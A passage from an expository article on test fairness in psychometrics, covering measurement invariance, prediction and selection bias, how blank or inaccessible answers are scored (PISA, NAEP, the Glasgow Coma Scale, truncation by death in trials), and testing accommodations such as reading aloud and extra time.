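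Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert repeat in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), that the non-invariance is an artefact and does not weaken the index's power to explain and predict. According to Bratt, they also argue that averaging over a country cancels out the errors in individual answers. This is true of random errors, but not of an error that everyone in the country shares.

### Testing the dispute on survey data

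Bratt compared countries' plain averages with scores from the alignment method to see how much the choice of method matters in practice. He used questions about social and political trust from the European Social Survey, which 546,954 people in 39 countries answered in 11 rounds between 2002 and 2024. The averages and alignment scores correlated at 0.98 or higher in every round, although roughly 30 to 66 percent of the model's loadings and intercepts were non-invariant.

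However, the plain averages had confidence intervals that were too narrow, judged against those from alignment. For changes in political trust within a single country, the two methods' results correlated at only 0.90 in the UK and 0.79 in Belgium. Bratt therefore recommends plain averages for describing groups, preferably checked with a second method, and advises against using them to analyse individuals.

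Two methods can also agree because both are wrong in the same way. In the tenth round, during the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries replaced the interviewer with an online questionnaire. People in those countries reported much lower trust than in the rounds before and after, probably because people give more favourable answers when an interviewer is present. Countries that kept their interviewers had no such drop. The alignment method did not detect the problem. Among 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, it flagged 18 percent of the parameters for political trust in the tenth round, compared with 27 percent in the ninth and 23 percent in the eleventh. The plain averages and the alignment scores still correlated above 0.99. The new format had presumably lowered the answers to all the items together, so no single item stood out.

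Passing a test of invariance is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. Raykov, whom Bratt cites, is among those who argue on logical grounds that invariance does not imply comparability. If one translation has a question about trust in neighbours and another has one about trust in strangers, the two versions could happen to have equal loadings and intercepts while measuring different things.

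The deepest disagreement is over what the researcher is comparing. A researcher who reports how far people in two countries agree with five given statements needs no latent trait and can average the answers, provided that the statements mean the same in both languages. But concluding that people in one country are more trusting, or more depressed, is a claim about a trait underlying the answers, and the researcher then has to explain why the gap differs from item to item. Meuleman and colleagues object that the critics give too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative. This seems fair, since people who use a values index usually want to explain behaviour with it. The formative reading is even less plausible for an arithmetic test, because hardly anyone thinks that a pupil's ability consists of her answers to these twenty problems.

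### Predicting outcomes

Admissions offices care more about what a test score predicts than about what it measures. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, proposed a definition that suits them, under which a test is biased for members of a group if it leads to "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them. To check for this bias, the analyst fits a regression line in each group that predicts an outcome, such as college grades, from test scores, and sees whether the lines are the same.

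In a 1968 journal article, Cleary applied the definition to the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), using samples of Black and White students at three racially integrated American colleges. The lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. They did differ at the third, in the southwest, where the prediction was too high for Black students. Cleary concluded that the test was slightly biased in their favour there. Meade and Tonidandel (2015), in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, describe her method as a central one for judging test bias, but consider it deeply flawed. The 1999 edition of the *Standards* used the same definition.

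It conflicts with measurement invariance, as a small model shows. Let θ be a student's ability, X the test score and Y the later grade, with

X = θ + e and Y = θ + u

The errors e and u are independent of each other and of θ, and they have a mean of zero and the same spread in both groups. Ability has a variance of 1 in each group, but its mean is 0 in group A and −1 in group B. The variance of e is 0.25, so the test's reliability, the share of score variance that comes from ability, is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The test is perfectly invariant because a student's group has no effect on X once θ is fixed.

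To predict a grade, the college first has to estimate θ from X. The best estimate is a weighted average of the student's own score and the average ability μ of the student's group:

E(θ | X, group) = 0.8X + 0.2μ

Since u averages zero, this is also the best prediction of Y. The prediction line is 0.8X in group A and 0.8X − 0.2 in group B, so a student who scores 1 has an expected grade of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the college uses group A's line for everyone, it will overpredict grades in group B by 0.2 at every score. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased in favour of group B, even though it is perfectly invariant.

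The reason is that the further a score lies above a group's average, the more of it is typically due to luck, such as a good day or a correct guess, which won't help with next year's grades. A score of 1 is one unit above the average in A but two units above it in B, so luck typically accounts for more of it in B. Borsboom and colleagues call this Kelley's paradox, after the psychologist whose 1927 formula implies it. The paradox disappears if the test has no measurement error or the groups have the same average ability.

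The college could make the two lines equal by making the test unfair. If it took 0.25 points off every score in group B, the line for B would become 0.8(X + 0.25) − 0.2 = 0.8X, the same as for A. The test would then pass Cleary's check, although students in B would score a quarter of a point lower than equally able students in A. Adding items that are too hard for B would have the same effect. Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that a test that fits the factor model cannot have both equal measurement and equal prediction, except in unusual cases. Borsboom and colleagues suspect that psychologists overlooked this conflict because they treated the outcome as if it were the trait, and assumed that if the line predicting Y from X is the same in two groups, the line predicting X from Y must be the same too.

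Predicting test scores from grades, instead of grades from test scores, can reverse the conclusion about bias for the same test and students. Suppose that grades are as reliable as the test. Then the best prediction of the test score from the grade Y is 0.8Y in group A and 0.8Y − 0.2 in group B. Among students with equal grades, those in B have lower test scores on average, so the test now appears to be biased against B.

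This makes results like Cleary's hard to interpret. The southwestern college's line predicted grades that were too high for Black students, possibly because the test was invariant and the groups there differed in average ability. The test might instead have favoured Black students, or their circumstances at college might have lowered their grades. The equal lines at the other two colleges don't show that the test was unbiased, because if the groups there differed in ability, a test that penalised the lower-scoring group might also produce equal lines. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, conclude more generally that studies using only observed variables usually cannot establish whether a test has measurement bias.

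Borsboom and colleagues would reserve the word "bias" for unequal measurement, partly because prediction depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of which outcome to use and when to measure it. If bias meant unequal prediction, the same test could be biased for first-year grades and unbiased for final ones. Unequal prediction is still a problem, because a college that uses one prediction line for everyone will make systematic mistakes about one group.

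### Selecting people at a cut-off

Colleges and employers often turn scores into a yes or a no. In the model above, let an applicant be suitable if θ is above 0, and let the college accept everyone with X above 0. An applicant's chance of acceptance then depends only on ability, whatever the group. Many people would expect the error rates to be equal as well, but if ability and the errors follow normal curves, they are not:

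| Rate | Group A (average ability 0) | Group B (average ability −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of suitable applicants whom the college accepts | 85% | 78% |
| Positive predictive value: share of accepted applicants who are suitable | 85% | 67% |
| Specificity: share of unsuitable applicants whom the college rejects | 85% | 93% |
| Negative predictive value: share of rejected applicants who are unsuitable | 85% | 96% |

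A suitable applicant from B is more likely to be turned away than one from A, and an accepted applicant from B is more likely to be unsuitable. Borsboom and colleagues say a test has selection invariance if all four rates are equal across groups. They proved that, under assumptions like these, a test cannot have both measurement and selection invariance when the groups differ in average ability.

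Their own numerical example shows why. All the applicants are suitable, but in both groups those just above the threshold fail the test with a probability of 0.16, and those well above it fail with a probability of 0.02. In the lower group, 80 percent of the applicants are just above the threshold, so 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 13 percent, fail. In the higher group, only 20 percent are just above it, and about 5 percent fail. The failure rates differ because most mistakes happen near the cut-off, and the lower group has a larger share of its applicants there.

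In simulations of groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart, Borsboom and colleagues found that sensitivity differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. Positive predictive values differed by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable. A test can be less reliable among a college's applicants than its published reliability suggests if they have already sorted themselves by ability, because they then differ less from each other than people in general do. More items near the cut-off would help, because errors there can change the decision. Separate cut-offs could equalise some of the error rates, but then some people with the same score would get different decisions.

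Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, found that two of the original inequalities for groups with unequal spread were reversed, and corrected them. They also showed that the conflict does not require normal distributions or a linear relation between score and trait. Broadly, it arises if more able people have a better chance of acceptance and the distributions of ability in the two groups have the same general shape, from a family that includes the normal and the uniform.

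They also compare the result with one from research on the fairness of machine-learning predictions, published in 2017 by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. That result assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups. If suitable people are rarer in one group, a smaller share of those accepted from it will be suitable, so the predictive values must differ. Borsboom and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the groups are treated equally at each level of ability, and under their model all four rates differ.

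### Comparing two people with the same score

Psychologists also use tests to compare individuals. Measurement invariance concerns the scores of people with the same trait level, but a psychologist comparing two people knows their scores and wants to infer their trait levels. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, defines person comparison invariance as the condition that people with the same sum score have the same expected trait level, whatever their group.

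Scalar invariance does not ensure this. The groups must also have the same average trait and the same coefficient omega, which is the share of the variance in sum scores that the trait accounts for. Let κ be the average trait in group F, on a scale where the average in group R is 0. For two people with the same score, the expected trait of the one from F minus that of the one from R is

κ(1 − ω_F) + (ω_F − ω_R)C

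where C is the score's distance from group R's average, measured in units of the trait. In the college example, B is group F, κ is −1 and both omegas are 0.8, so the difference is −0.2. This is the same gap as between the two prediction lines, because the problem is the same one, with the trait itself as the outcome to predict.

The gap is often small. Sočan reanalysed data from a ten-item questionnaire on psychological resilience, scored from 0 to 40, which had scalar invariance between people with more and less education. The more educated group averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher, and its scores were less reliable (an omega of 0.79 against 0.84). When two people had the same score and it was below about 33, the more educated one had the higher expected resilience, but the difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or less. Sočan tentatively treats smaller differences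 as negligible.

Whether to correct for the gap depends on the purpose. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, distinguishes between tests as measurements and tests as contests. A doctor making a diagnosis should use everything that improves the estimate, including the patient's group. In a contest for a college place, Wainer considers it wrong to prefer one of two people with the same score because that person's mother had more education. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but warn that if equal scores are treated equally, more of the accepted students from a minority group may then fail, and people may take this as support for their prejudices.

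All of these positions assume that the answers contain some information about the trait in both groups. In the formula 0.8X + 0.2μ, a less reliable test would give the person's score less weight and the group's average more. If the people in one group cannot read an arithmetic test and all hand in empty sheets, their scores should get no weight. The best estimate for each of them is then μ, the group's average ability, which the test was supposed to measure. Treating the test as formative does not help, because the total score on twenty unread problems does not summarize anything about arithmetic.

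## What happens to the measurement when one group cannot attempt the test

If 100 people who cannot read hand in empty sheets for a test of twenty arithmetic word problems, the analyst still has 2,000 zeros and can put them into the same models as any other answers. The item response curve shows why these zeros contain no information about the group's arithmetic ability.

### A flat item response curve

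For people who can read an item, the curve rises with the latent trait θ. For people who cannot, it is

P(X = 1 | θ, no access) = c

where c is 0 if they have to write an answer, and 0.25 if they tick one of four options at random. Since θ does not appear on the right-hand side, the curve is a horizontal line.

Analysts infer θ from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers at each level of the trait. Suppose a test-taker who can read gets all twenty problems wrong, and each problem has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The likelihood is 0.38 at θ = −3 but only about one in a million at θ = 0, so these answers are about 400,000 times more probable at the lower level. If a non-reader leaves everything blank, the likelihood is 1 at every level, so the blanks give no evidence about her θ. If she guesses and gets x problems right, the likelihood is 0.25^x × 0.75^(20−x),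 which doesn't depend on θ either. In both cases, the result gives the analyst no reason to change a prior belief about her arithmetic.

An analyst who doesn't know that the test-taker can't read will apply the readers' curve to her empty sheet and conclude, with great confidence, that she is very bad at arithmetic. A longer test increases this misplaced confidence. With forty problems, the odds in favour of the lower level would be about 160 billion to 1.

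The same holds for a whole group. The share of correct answers to expect in group g is the average of the curve over the group's distribution of the trait, f_g(θ):

∫ c f_g(θ) dθ = c

A group of accountants and a group of small children would get the same result if neither could read the test, and testing more people would not reveal a difference between them. In the anchor problem, one item known to be fair was enough to fix a group's position on the scale, but no item can do so here because none of the answers depends on θ. Borsboom points out that a biased test may still rank people correctly within each group, so a researcher can use it to study, say, whether drinking affects cognitive functioning among Spanish speakers. An inaccessible test cannot be used this way because it cannot correctly rank the people who are unable to read it.

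An empty sheet can be indirect evidence of weak arithmetic if reading and arithmetic go together, as they often do where people learn both at school. Suppose half of all adults are good at arithmetic, and that 80 percent of these can read but only 40 percent of the others can. Of every 100 adults, 40 cannot read, and 10 of those 40 are good at arithmetic. An analyst who learns that someone cannot read should therefore lower the probability that she is good at arithmetic from 50 to 25 percent. But asking her whether she can read would have given the same information without the twenty problems. The 25 percent figure may also be quite wrong for market traders who never went to school but practise arithmetic every day.

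### What the usual checks would find

Exclusion violates measurement invariance about as severely as possible, because a very able non-reader has no chance on an item that an equally able reader almost always gets right. In the account that explains bias by a second ability, η, everyone in the excluded group has the same value of η, so the group's answers provide no evidence of what would happen with a different value.

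The standard checks can still miss the problem. Multiple-group factor analysis works on variances and covariances, which are all zero in a group whose answers are all scored zero, so the analyst cannot complete even the first of its four steps. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure also fails. Each term in its two sums multiplies a number from one group by a number from the other. Every term is zero, because there are no non-readers in the bands above a total score of zero and nobody in the band at zero has a right answer. The ratio α is therefore 0 divided by 0, and the procedure flags no items.

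If the non-readers guess, the procedure gives a result, but a misleading one. Suppose the twenty problems are equally difficult for readers and have the same slope. A reader with five right answers is then equally likely to have got each problem right, and so is a guesser with five. Within each band the groups look the same on every item, α is close to 1, and the test appears free of DIF. If some problems are easier than others, the easy ones will seem to favour readers and the hard ones guessers. Factor analysis does better with guessers, because their success on one problem is unrelated to their success on the next, so the analyst will find no common factor in that group. The lack of a common factor is a good reason to suspect a barrier, though it doesn't reveal anyone's ability.

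Partial exclusion can make a test look more reliable. Suppose that in the village where 60 adults can read and 40 cannot, the readers' scores average 12 with a standard deviation of 4, and the analyst gives each non-reader a zero. The variance of all 100 scores is then 44.2, of which 34.6, or 78 percent, comes from the difference between readers and non-readers. Items that the same 40 people all fail correlate strongly with each other, which raises the usual measures of reliability, but the test would be very consistent mostly in distinguishing villagers who can read from those who cannot.

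### When only some items are out of reach

Suppose an examiner reads twenty problems aloud to blind and sighted pupils, but five of the problems refer to a printed graph. With access to everything, both groups would get 70 percent right. The blind pupils get 70 percent of the other fifteen right, which is 10.5 points. Their percentage score depends on what the analyst does with the remaining five:

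| Treatment of the five graph problems | Blind pupils' score | Correct if, with access, they would have got |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 52.5% | None of the five right |
| Credit the guessing rate for four options | 58.8% | A quarter of the five right |
| Leave them out | 70% | The same share right as on the other fifteen |
| Count them as right | 77.5% | All five right |

The analyst cannot tell from the answers which row is correct. Without an assumption about the five problems, the analyst knows only that the score with access would have been between 52.5 and 77.5 percent. Statisticians call such limits worst-case bounds. They are 25 points apart because a quarter of the test is missing, and testing more blind pupils would not narrow the gap.

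The sighted pupils score 70 percent, so on this evidence the blind pupils could be anywhere from 17.5 points worse to 7.5 points better, and the analyst can't tell which group is ahead. If the sighted pupils had scored only 50 percent, the blind pupils would be ahead even on the least favourable assumption. But if all twenty problems require sight, the bounds on the blind pupils' score are 0 and 100 percent, and no score by the sighted pupils could show which group is ahead.

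Leaving the five problems out gives the right answer here only because they are no harder than the rest. Suppose instead that pupils with access get 80 percent of the fifteen right but only 40 percent of the graph problems. The sighted pupils still score 70 percent overall, while the blind pupils score 80 percent on what they attempted and seem better. Comparing both groups on the same fifteen problems removes this error, since each then scores 80 percent. This comparison is fair but covers less. If the graph problems were the only ones about rates of change, it does not cover that topic at all.

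An analyst can narrow the bounds with an assumption weaker than any in the table. If sighted pupils find the graph problems harder than the rest, it may be reasonable to assume that blind pupils would too if they had access. In the original example, that assumption would lower the upper limit from 77.5 to 70 percent. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption, which the blind pupils' answers cannot confirm.

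### How testers treat blank answers

Large testing programmes face a milder version of this problem, because many pupils who can read an item leave it blank. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, scored all blanks as wrong until 2012. According to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, since 2015 PISA has treated items a pupil did not reach as if they had not been on that pupil's test, but it still counts skipped items as wrong.

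In *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, Robitzsch (2021) compared several ways of treating missing answers, using the 2018 mathematics answers of 167,092 pupils in 45 countries. Swedish pupils had left 12.7 percent of their answers blank and Malaysian pupils only 1.2 percent. When he scored blanks as wrong, Sweden averaged 491.8 and Malaysia 435.8. When he ignored blanks and estimated ability from the remaining answers, Sweden rose to 501.3 and Malaysia fell to 423.3, which widened the gap from 56 to 78 points. The choice mattered much less for most countries, and the two treatments differed by 3 points on average.

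Which treatment is right depends on why pupils leave blanks. Robitzsch's preferred model gives the probability that a pupil answers an item as

P(answers | X, ξ) = Ψ(ξ − β − δX)

Ψ is the same S-shaped function as in the item response curve. Here ξ is the pupil's general tendency to answer, rather than the trait being tested, and β describes how often people skip the item. X is 1 if the pupil's answer is right, or would have been, and 0 otherwise. If δ is 0, then among pupils with the same general tendency to answer, skipping the item is unrelated to whether they would have got it right. If δ is a large negative number, every pupil who would have been right answers, so only pupils who would have been wrong leave blanks. The data are then "not missing at random", and scoring blanks as zero is correct.

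In Robitzsch's simulations with a tenth of the answers missing, scoring blanks as wrong when δ was 0, the condition that suits ignoring them, made the average ability 0.14 standard deviations too low. Ignoring them when δ was −10, the condition that suits scoring them as wrong, made it about 0.16 too high. The PISA data were nearer the second case for questions where pupils had to write their own answer, but less so for multiple choice. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) reports a similar difference between subject areas. Whether people answered depended clearly on ability for a set of mostly mathematical items, but only weakly for logic and verbal comprehension. The paper describes a penalty as reasonable for the mostly mathematical set. Ulitzsch, Zhang and Pohl (2024), in *A model-based approach to the disentanglement and differential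 treatment*, distinguish pupils who skip an item because they have lost interest from those who cannot solve it and give up.

A blind pupil leaves the graph problem blank whether or not she could have solved it, so her δ is 0. Ignoring the problem is then a sound way to estimate her arithmetic ability, provided the other problems measure the same trait. But this method multiplies only the probabilities of the answers a person gave. If she could answer none of the problems, there are no probabilities to multiply, and the likelihood is 1 at every level of θ, as it was with the flat curve.

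Another of Robitzsch's reasons for scoring blanks as wrong is that countries could otherwise raise their averages by having pupils skip questions they find hard. That concern doesn't apply to a pupil who cannot see the graph, but it does apply to officials who decide which pupils are unable to take a test. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which compares American states, schools may exclude some pupils with disabilities and some who are learning English. NISS's *Full Population Estimates for NAEP* (2009), a report by a panel of technical experts, notes that inclusion rates differ between states. A state that excludes more of its weaker pupils will tend to have a higher average.

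The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, publishes estimates of how whole states might have scored if excluded pupils had taken part. NCES describes these as "what-if" scenarios and does not count them as official scores. They are based on NAEP's information about pupils with disabilities and English learners. AIR's *A Validity Study of the NAEP Full Population Estimates* (2013) compared the estimates with 2011 mathematics results from pupils whom schools would normally have excluded. These pupils took the test with a calculator or with easier booklets. The check therefore covers only pupils for whom some version of the test works. For other pupils, the estimates rest on the assumption that they resemble pupils who did take it.

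Teachers make similar decisions on a smaller scale when they grade blank answers. *Missing Data on Physics Exams* (2026) treats a blank as the exam's failure to collect information, partly because the rate of blanks varied greatly between sections of a course. If some groups of students leave more blanks than others, scoring them as zero may add to inequity. The paper concedes that an instructor may be content with a grade that reflects behaviour as well as understanding, and that its authors have graded this way themselves. A zero is defensible if the grade is meant to reflect both, but a difference in grades then can't be read as a difference in understanding of physics alone.

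Doctors who use the Glasgow Coma Scale have an explicit rule for patients who cannot attempt part of the test. The scale rates eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, for a total between 3 and 15. A patient with a breathing tube cannot speak, so Glasgow Coma Scale's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells doctors to record speech as "NT", for not testable, and never as 1, and not to report a total. If such a patient has full marks for eyes and movement, scoring speech as 1 would give a total of 11, which counts as a moderate head injury. But if speech could be tested, the total could be anywhere from 11 to 15, and 13 or above counts as mild.

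*Early cerebrospinal fluid elevations of pTau-217 in severe traumatic brain injury subjects* departed from the rule by giving patients with breathing tubes a 1 for speech so that it could compute a total score. It limited the resulting distortion by marking these patients in its analyses and using the movement score alone to define a severe injury.

### What a pass shows and what a failure shows

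An examiner often doesn't know whether a test-taker had access. Suppose someone is as likely to have an ability as not. With access, people who have the ability pass 90 percent of the time and people who lack it pass 10 percent of the time. Without access nobody passes. If q is the probability that she has access, and access is unrelated to the ability, Bayes' rule gives

P(able | failure) = (1 − 0.9q) / (2 − q)

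P(able | pass) = 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1q) = 0.9

In the second formula, q cancels out because anyone who passed must have had access. It remains in the first because someone could fail for lack of either ability or access.

| Probability of access | Able, after a failure | Able, after a pass | Able, after a pass, if people without access pass 10% of the time by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
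| 50% | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 0.50 | Cannot happen | 0.50 |

If a group certainly has access to the test, a pass and a failure are equally informative. If access is only 10 percent likely, a failure barely lowers the initial 0.5 probability that the group has the ability, while a pass is still equally strong evidence. So if one group passes and a group with doubtful access fails, a researcher has good evidence that the first group has the ability but little evidence that the second lacks it.

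Guessing weakens the evidence from a pass, as the last column shows, because a pass no longer proves that the person had access. It hardly affects the evidence from a failure. A longer test largely solves the problem of lucky passes. If a pass requires 15 right answers on 20 four-option questions, someone guessing at random will pass about four times in a million.

Repeating the test doesn't do the same for failures. Suppose access is 50 percent likely and stays the same from one attempt to the next, and nobody without access can pass by guessing. After one failure, the probability that the person is able is 0.37, but after twenty failures in a row it is back up to 0.47. Someone who had access but lacked the ability would have passed about one attempt in ten, so an unbroken run of failures is mainly evidence of a barrier. Checking access separately is more useful, for instance by asking the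 person to read the first problem aloud. If she reads it without difficulty, q is close to 1 for that requirement, and her failure to solve the problem becomes informative.

### Unmeasured traits and traits that do not exist

The bounds of 0 and 100 percent make sense only if there is a true value somewhere between them. We can reasonably assume there is one for the trader's arithmetic, but not for an unmarried person's satisfaction with her marriage. Medical statisticians have studied this distinction closely, because patients in clinical trials sometimes die before researchers can measure the outcome. A patient who misses an appointment still has some quality of life that day, whereas a patient who has died has none to record. Statisticians call the second problem truncation by death.

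ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline for drug trials, defines missing data as data that would have been meaningful but were not collected, and distinguishes them from data that do not exist. A patient's death is one reason data may not exist. Amputation of the leg is another in a trial of a treatment for diabetic foot ulcers, because the patient no longer has symptoms in that foot to measure.

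Comparing only the survivors can make a harmful treatment look helpful. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* describes a hypothetical trial that compares knee pain after a year in patients with and without surgery, where surgery increases the risk of death. To add invented numbers, suppose each group has 80 robust patients, whose pain is 3 out of 10, and 20 frail patients, whose pain is 7. Surgery relieves nobody's pain and kills all the frail patients. Average pain is then 3 among the survivors of surgery and 3.8 in the other group, so surgery seems to have reduced pain.

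*Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) explains that such a comparison is between different kinds of people. The effect on the outcome is defined only for "always-survivors", who would be alive under either treatment. In the example, these are the 80 robust patients, for whom the effect is zero. In a real trial, nobody can identify them with certainty, because each patient receives only one treatment. Comparing only those who managed to take an arithmetic test carries a similar risk, since the people in a village who can read may also be those with the most schooling.

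Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, show how the choice of question determines the analysis. They used a trial with 686 patients whose cancer was compressing the spinal canal. Half received a single dose of radiotherapy and half received several doses over five days. After eight weeks, 267 patients had died and another 171 were alive but had no recorded quality of life. The researchers could estimate values for the 171 from other information. For the 267, they had to decide what they wanted to know:

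| Question | Quality of life with a single dose, compared with several (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| What would the difference be if nobody had died? | −3.83 |
| What is it if death counts as a score of 0? | −3.25 |
| What is it for the last score while alive? | −3.70 |
| What is it among patients who would survive either treatment? | −3.78 |

None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. They are also close to each other, partly because similar numbers of patients died in both groups. But they measure different things, and could be far apart in a trial where one treatment saved many more lives than the other.

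The question of what would have happened if nobody had died is the hardest to make sense of. *The estimands framework* objects that researchers usually cannot specify how the patients would have avoided death. This suggests a way to tell an unmeasured trait from an undefined one in testing. If a researcher can describe a change that would give the person access to the test without changing the trait, the trait exists and the test has failed to measure it. Reading the problems aloud to the trader is such a change, but there is none for the unmarried person.

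The two cases allow different conclusions about groups. If no one in a village can read the arithmetic test, its people may still be better or worse at arithmetic than their neighbours, and the difference is real but unknown. Unmarried people have no marriage to be satisfied with, so there is no difference in marital satisfaction to estimate between them and married people. It would be wrong to give the unmarried group an average of zero or to put bounds on its average.

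It is sometimes hard to tell which case applies. According to NISS, the NAEP panel was asked whether estimates for the full population are "a valid scientific construct". A pupil who has just arrived in the country and speaks no English has some level of mathematics, but whether she has a level of "mathematics as American schools teach it in English" depends on what the test's makers mean by that. Statisticians have similar disagreements about clinical trials. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025) asks what "existence of the measurements" means, because some statisticians treat certain outcomes as missing while others see an event that has to be part of the trial's question.

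### When the inability is what matters

A zero is the right score if the researcher wants to measure the inability itself. ICH allows trials to count an event such as death as part of the outcome when the event "meaningfully describes the patient's outcome". For example, researchers measuring physical functioning can give patients who die a value that stands for no ability to function. If a treatment saves lives, ICH considers it inappropriate to report only the average among survivors.

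In testing, this amounts to a different target ability. Suppose a council sends out written tax forms and wants to know how many adults can work out what they owe without help. Reading is now part of the target, so the trader's zero is an accurate measurement. If everyone in one village can read and 40 of the 100 adults in the next cannot, the council can conclude that the second village will have more trouble with the forms, but not that it is worse at arithmetic, even though someone could cite the same averages of 12 and 7.2 for both claims.

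The averages are also a poor guide to what the council should do. An average of 7.2 could mean that 60 people scored 12 and 40 could not read the form, or that everyone could read it but was weak at arithmetic. Reading lessons, or a clerk who reads the form aloud, would help in the first case but not in the second. ICH recommends that trials reporting an effect only for a particular kind of patient, such as those who would survive either treatment, also state what proportion of patients are of that kind. The council could likewise report that 60 percent of the second village could attempt the form, and that those who did averaged 12.

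## Changing the test so that the excluded group can take it

If someone reads the twenty word problems aloud to the market trader, her answers start to depend on her arithmetic, and her item response curve changes from flat to rising. The same change would ruin a test of whether adults can read. Before removing a barrier, an examiner therefore has to decide whether it is an access requirement or part of the target ability.

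### Reading aloud a mathematics test and a reading test

Suppose a pupil is good at arithmetic and understands stories well, but can't make out printed words. If a teacher reads her the mathematics test, she still has to do all the mathematics herself. Whether a reading test still measures reading when the teacher reads it aloud depends on how the test's makers define reading. If they mean turning print into words, the spoken version doesn't measure it at all. If they mean following a text and drawing conclusions from it, the spoken version still measures most of that ability and may be a fair test, although her score won't show whether she can read a letter from the bank.

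Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, recommends breaking a task down into the steps a test-taker takes, and asking the test's developers and the people who use its scores which steps matter. In one of his examples, a pupil with a severe visual impairment has a reader for a history exam, because the school wants to know how much history the pupil knows. In another, a law graduate whose brain injury affects motor control types the answers to the bar exam on a laptop.

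American disability law makes a similar distinction. *Angelo Binno v. The American Bar Association* (2016), a U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decision in a dispute over a law school admission test, quotes a federal rule on such exams. The rule requires the results to reflect the ability that the exam is supposed to test, not a disability that affects a person's senses, speech or use of the hands, unless the exam is meant to test those things.

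### Accommodation and modification

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* distinguish changes to a test that affect the ability it measures from changes that don't. The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education, which co-publishes the *Standards*, defines an adaptation as any change in a test's content, format or administration that gives access to people who would otherwise face an irrelevant barrier. An adaptation is called an accommodation if it leaves the meaning of the score unchanged and a modification if it alters that meaning. According to the *Standards*, scores from an accommodated test are comparable with ordinary scores, while scores from a modified test may not be.

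These definitions come from the 2014 edition, which is still current. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced that the publishers had appointed a committee to revise it. AERA and NCME have since held joint sessions to collect their members' comments.

The same change can be an accommodation in one test and a modification in another. A calculator changes what an arithmetic test measures, but in a chemistry test it may only remove an obstacle. Lovett thinks the distinction is sound in theory, but finds that people often don't know whether the scores are still comparable. He therefore uses "accommodation" for both kinds of change and treats comparability as a question for research.

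This uncertainty led to a dispute over whether to mark the scores of people who had received an accommodation. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), used to mark them, but in 2014 it agreed to stop permanently under a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The settlement also included about $7.7 million in payments to people who had asked for accommodations. Lawdragon quotes an LSAC spokeswoman as saying that "professional testing standards support" the marking. A mark gives law schools useful information if the accommodation changes what the score means, but otherwise it only reveals that the applicant has a disability.

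### Who gains from the change

One way to check an accommodation is to give it to people who don't face the barrier as well. If it only removes the barrier, it should help those who face it much more than the others. Researchers call this a differential boost, or the interaction hypothesis. They measure it as

boost = (gain of people with the barrier) − (gain of people without it)

where each gain is the average score with the change minus the average score without it. The following invented scores are out of 20.

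| Test and change | Poor readers | Fluent readers | Differential boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, read aloud | 6 → 12 | 14 → 14.5 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics, with a calculator | 6 → 9 | 14 → 17 | 0 |
| Recognising printed words, read aloud | 5 → 17 | 16 → 18 | 10 |

The first two rows show the expected results. Reading the mathematics test aloud helps mainly those who couldn't read it, while the calculator makes the problems easier for everyone. But the largest boost is in the third row, where reading the test aloud stops it from measuring the ability it was meant to measure. The poor readers gain most because they lack that ability. A differential boost is therefore good evidence for an accommodation only if the examiner has already established that the changed test still measures the target ability. A differential boost can also arise because the fluent readers are near the top of the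 scale and have little room to improve.

When a change helps everyone, Lovett advises checking again whether it affects the target skills and, if it doesn't, considering it as a feature of the test for everybody. This is the idea behind universal design, which Rodriguez and Thurlow trace to architecture. The makers plan the test from the start so that as many people as possible can use it.

The differential boost is one of five checks that S. E. Phillips proposed in 1994 and Lovett has updated. The other four concern whether the change affects the target skills, whether it alters the test's statistical properties, whether the person could manage under standard conditions, and whether the process for granting accommodations is reliable. Lovett gives figures that cast doubt on the reliability of that process. In the richest 1 percent of American schools, 5.8 percent of pupils had a disability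 plan that can entitle them to accommodations, compared with 1.5 percent in the poorest 1 percent. If access to extra time depends partly on money, extra time can add irrelevant differences to the scores as well as remove them.

### Extra time

A time limit can also hold back people without a disability. The legal commentary site Verdict describes two hypothetical applicants, Alan and Beth, who take an LSAT with 101 questions. Alan has time for every question and gets 81 right. Beth has time for only 77 and gets 76 of them right, then guesses on the other 24 and gets 5 right. Both score 81, but with another half-hour Beth might reach 91, while Alan would gain only two or three points.

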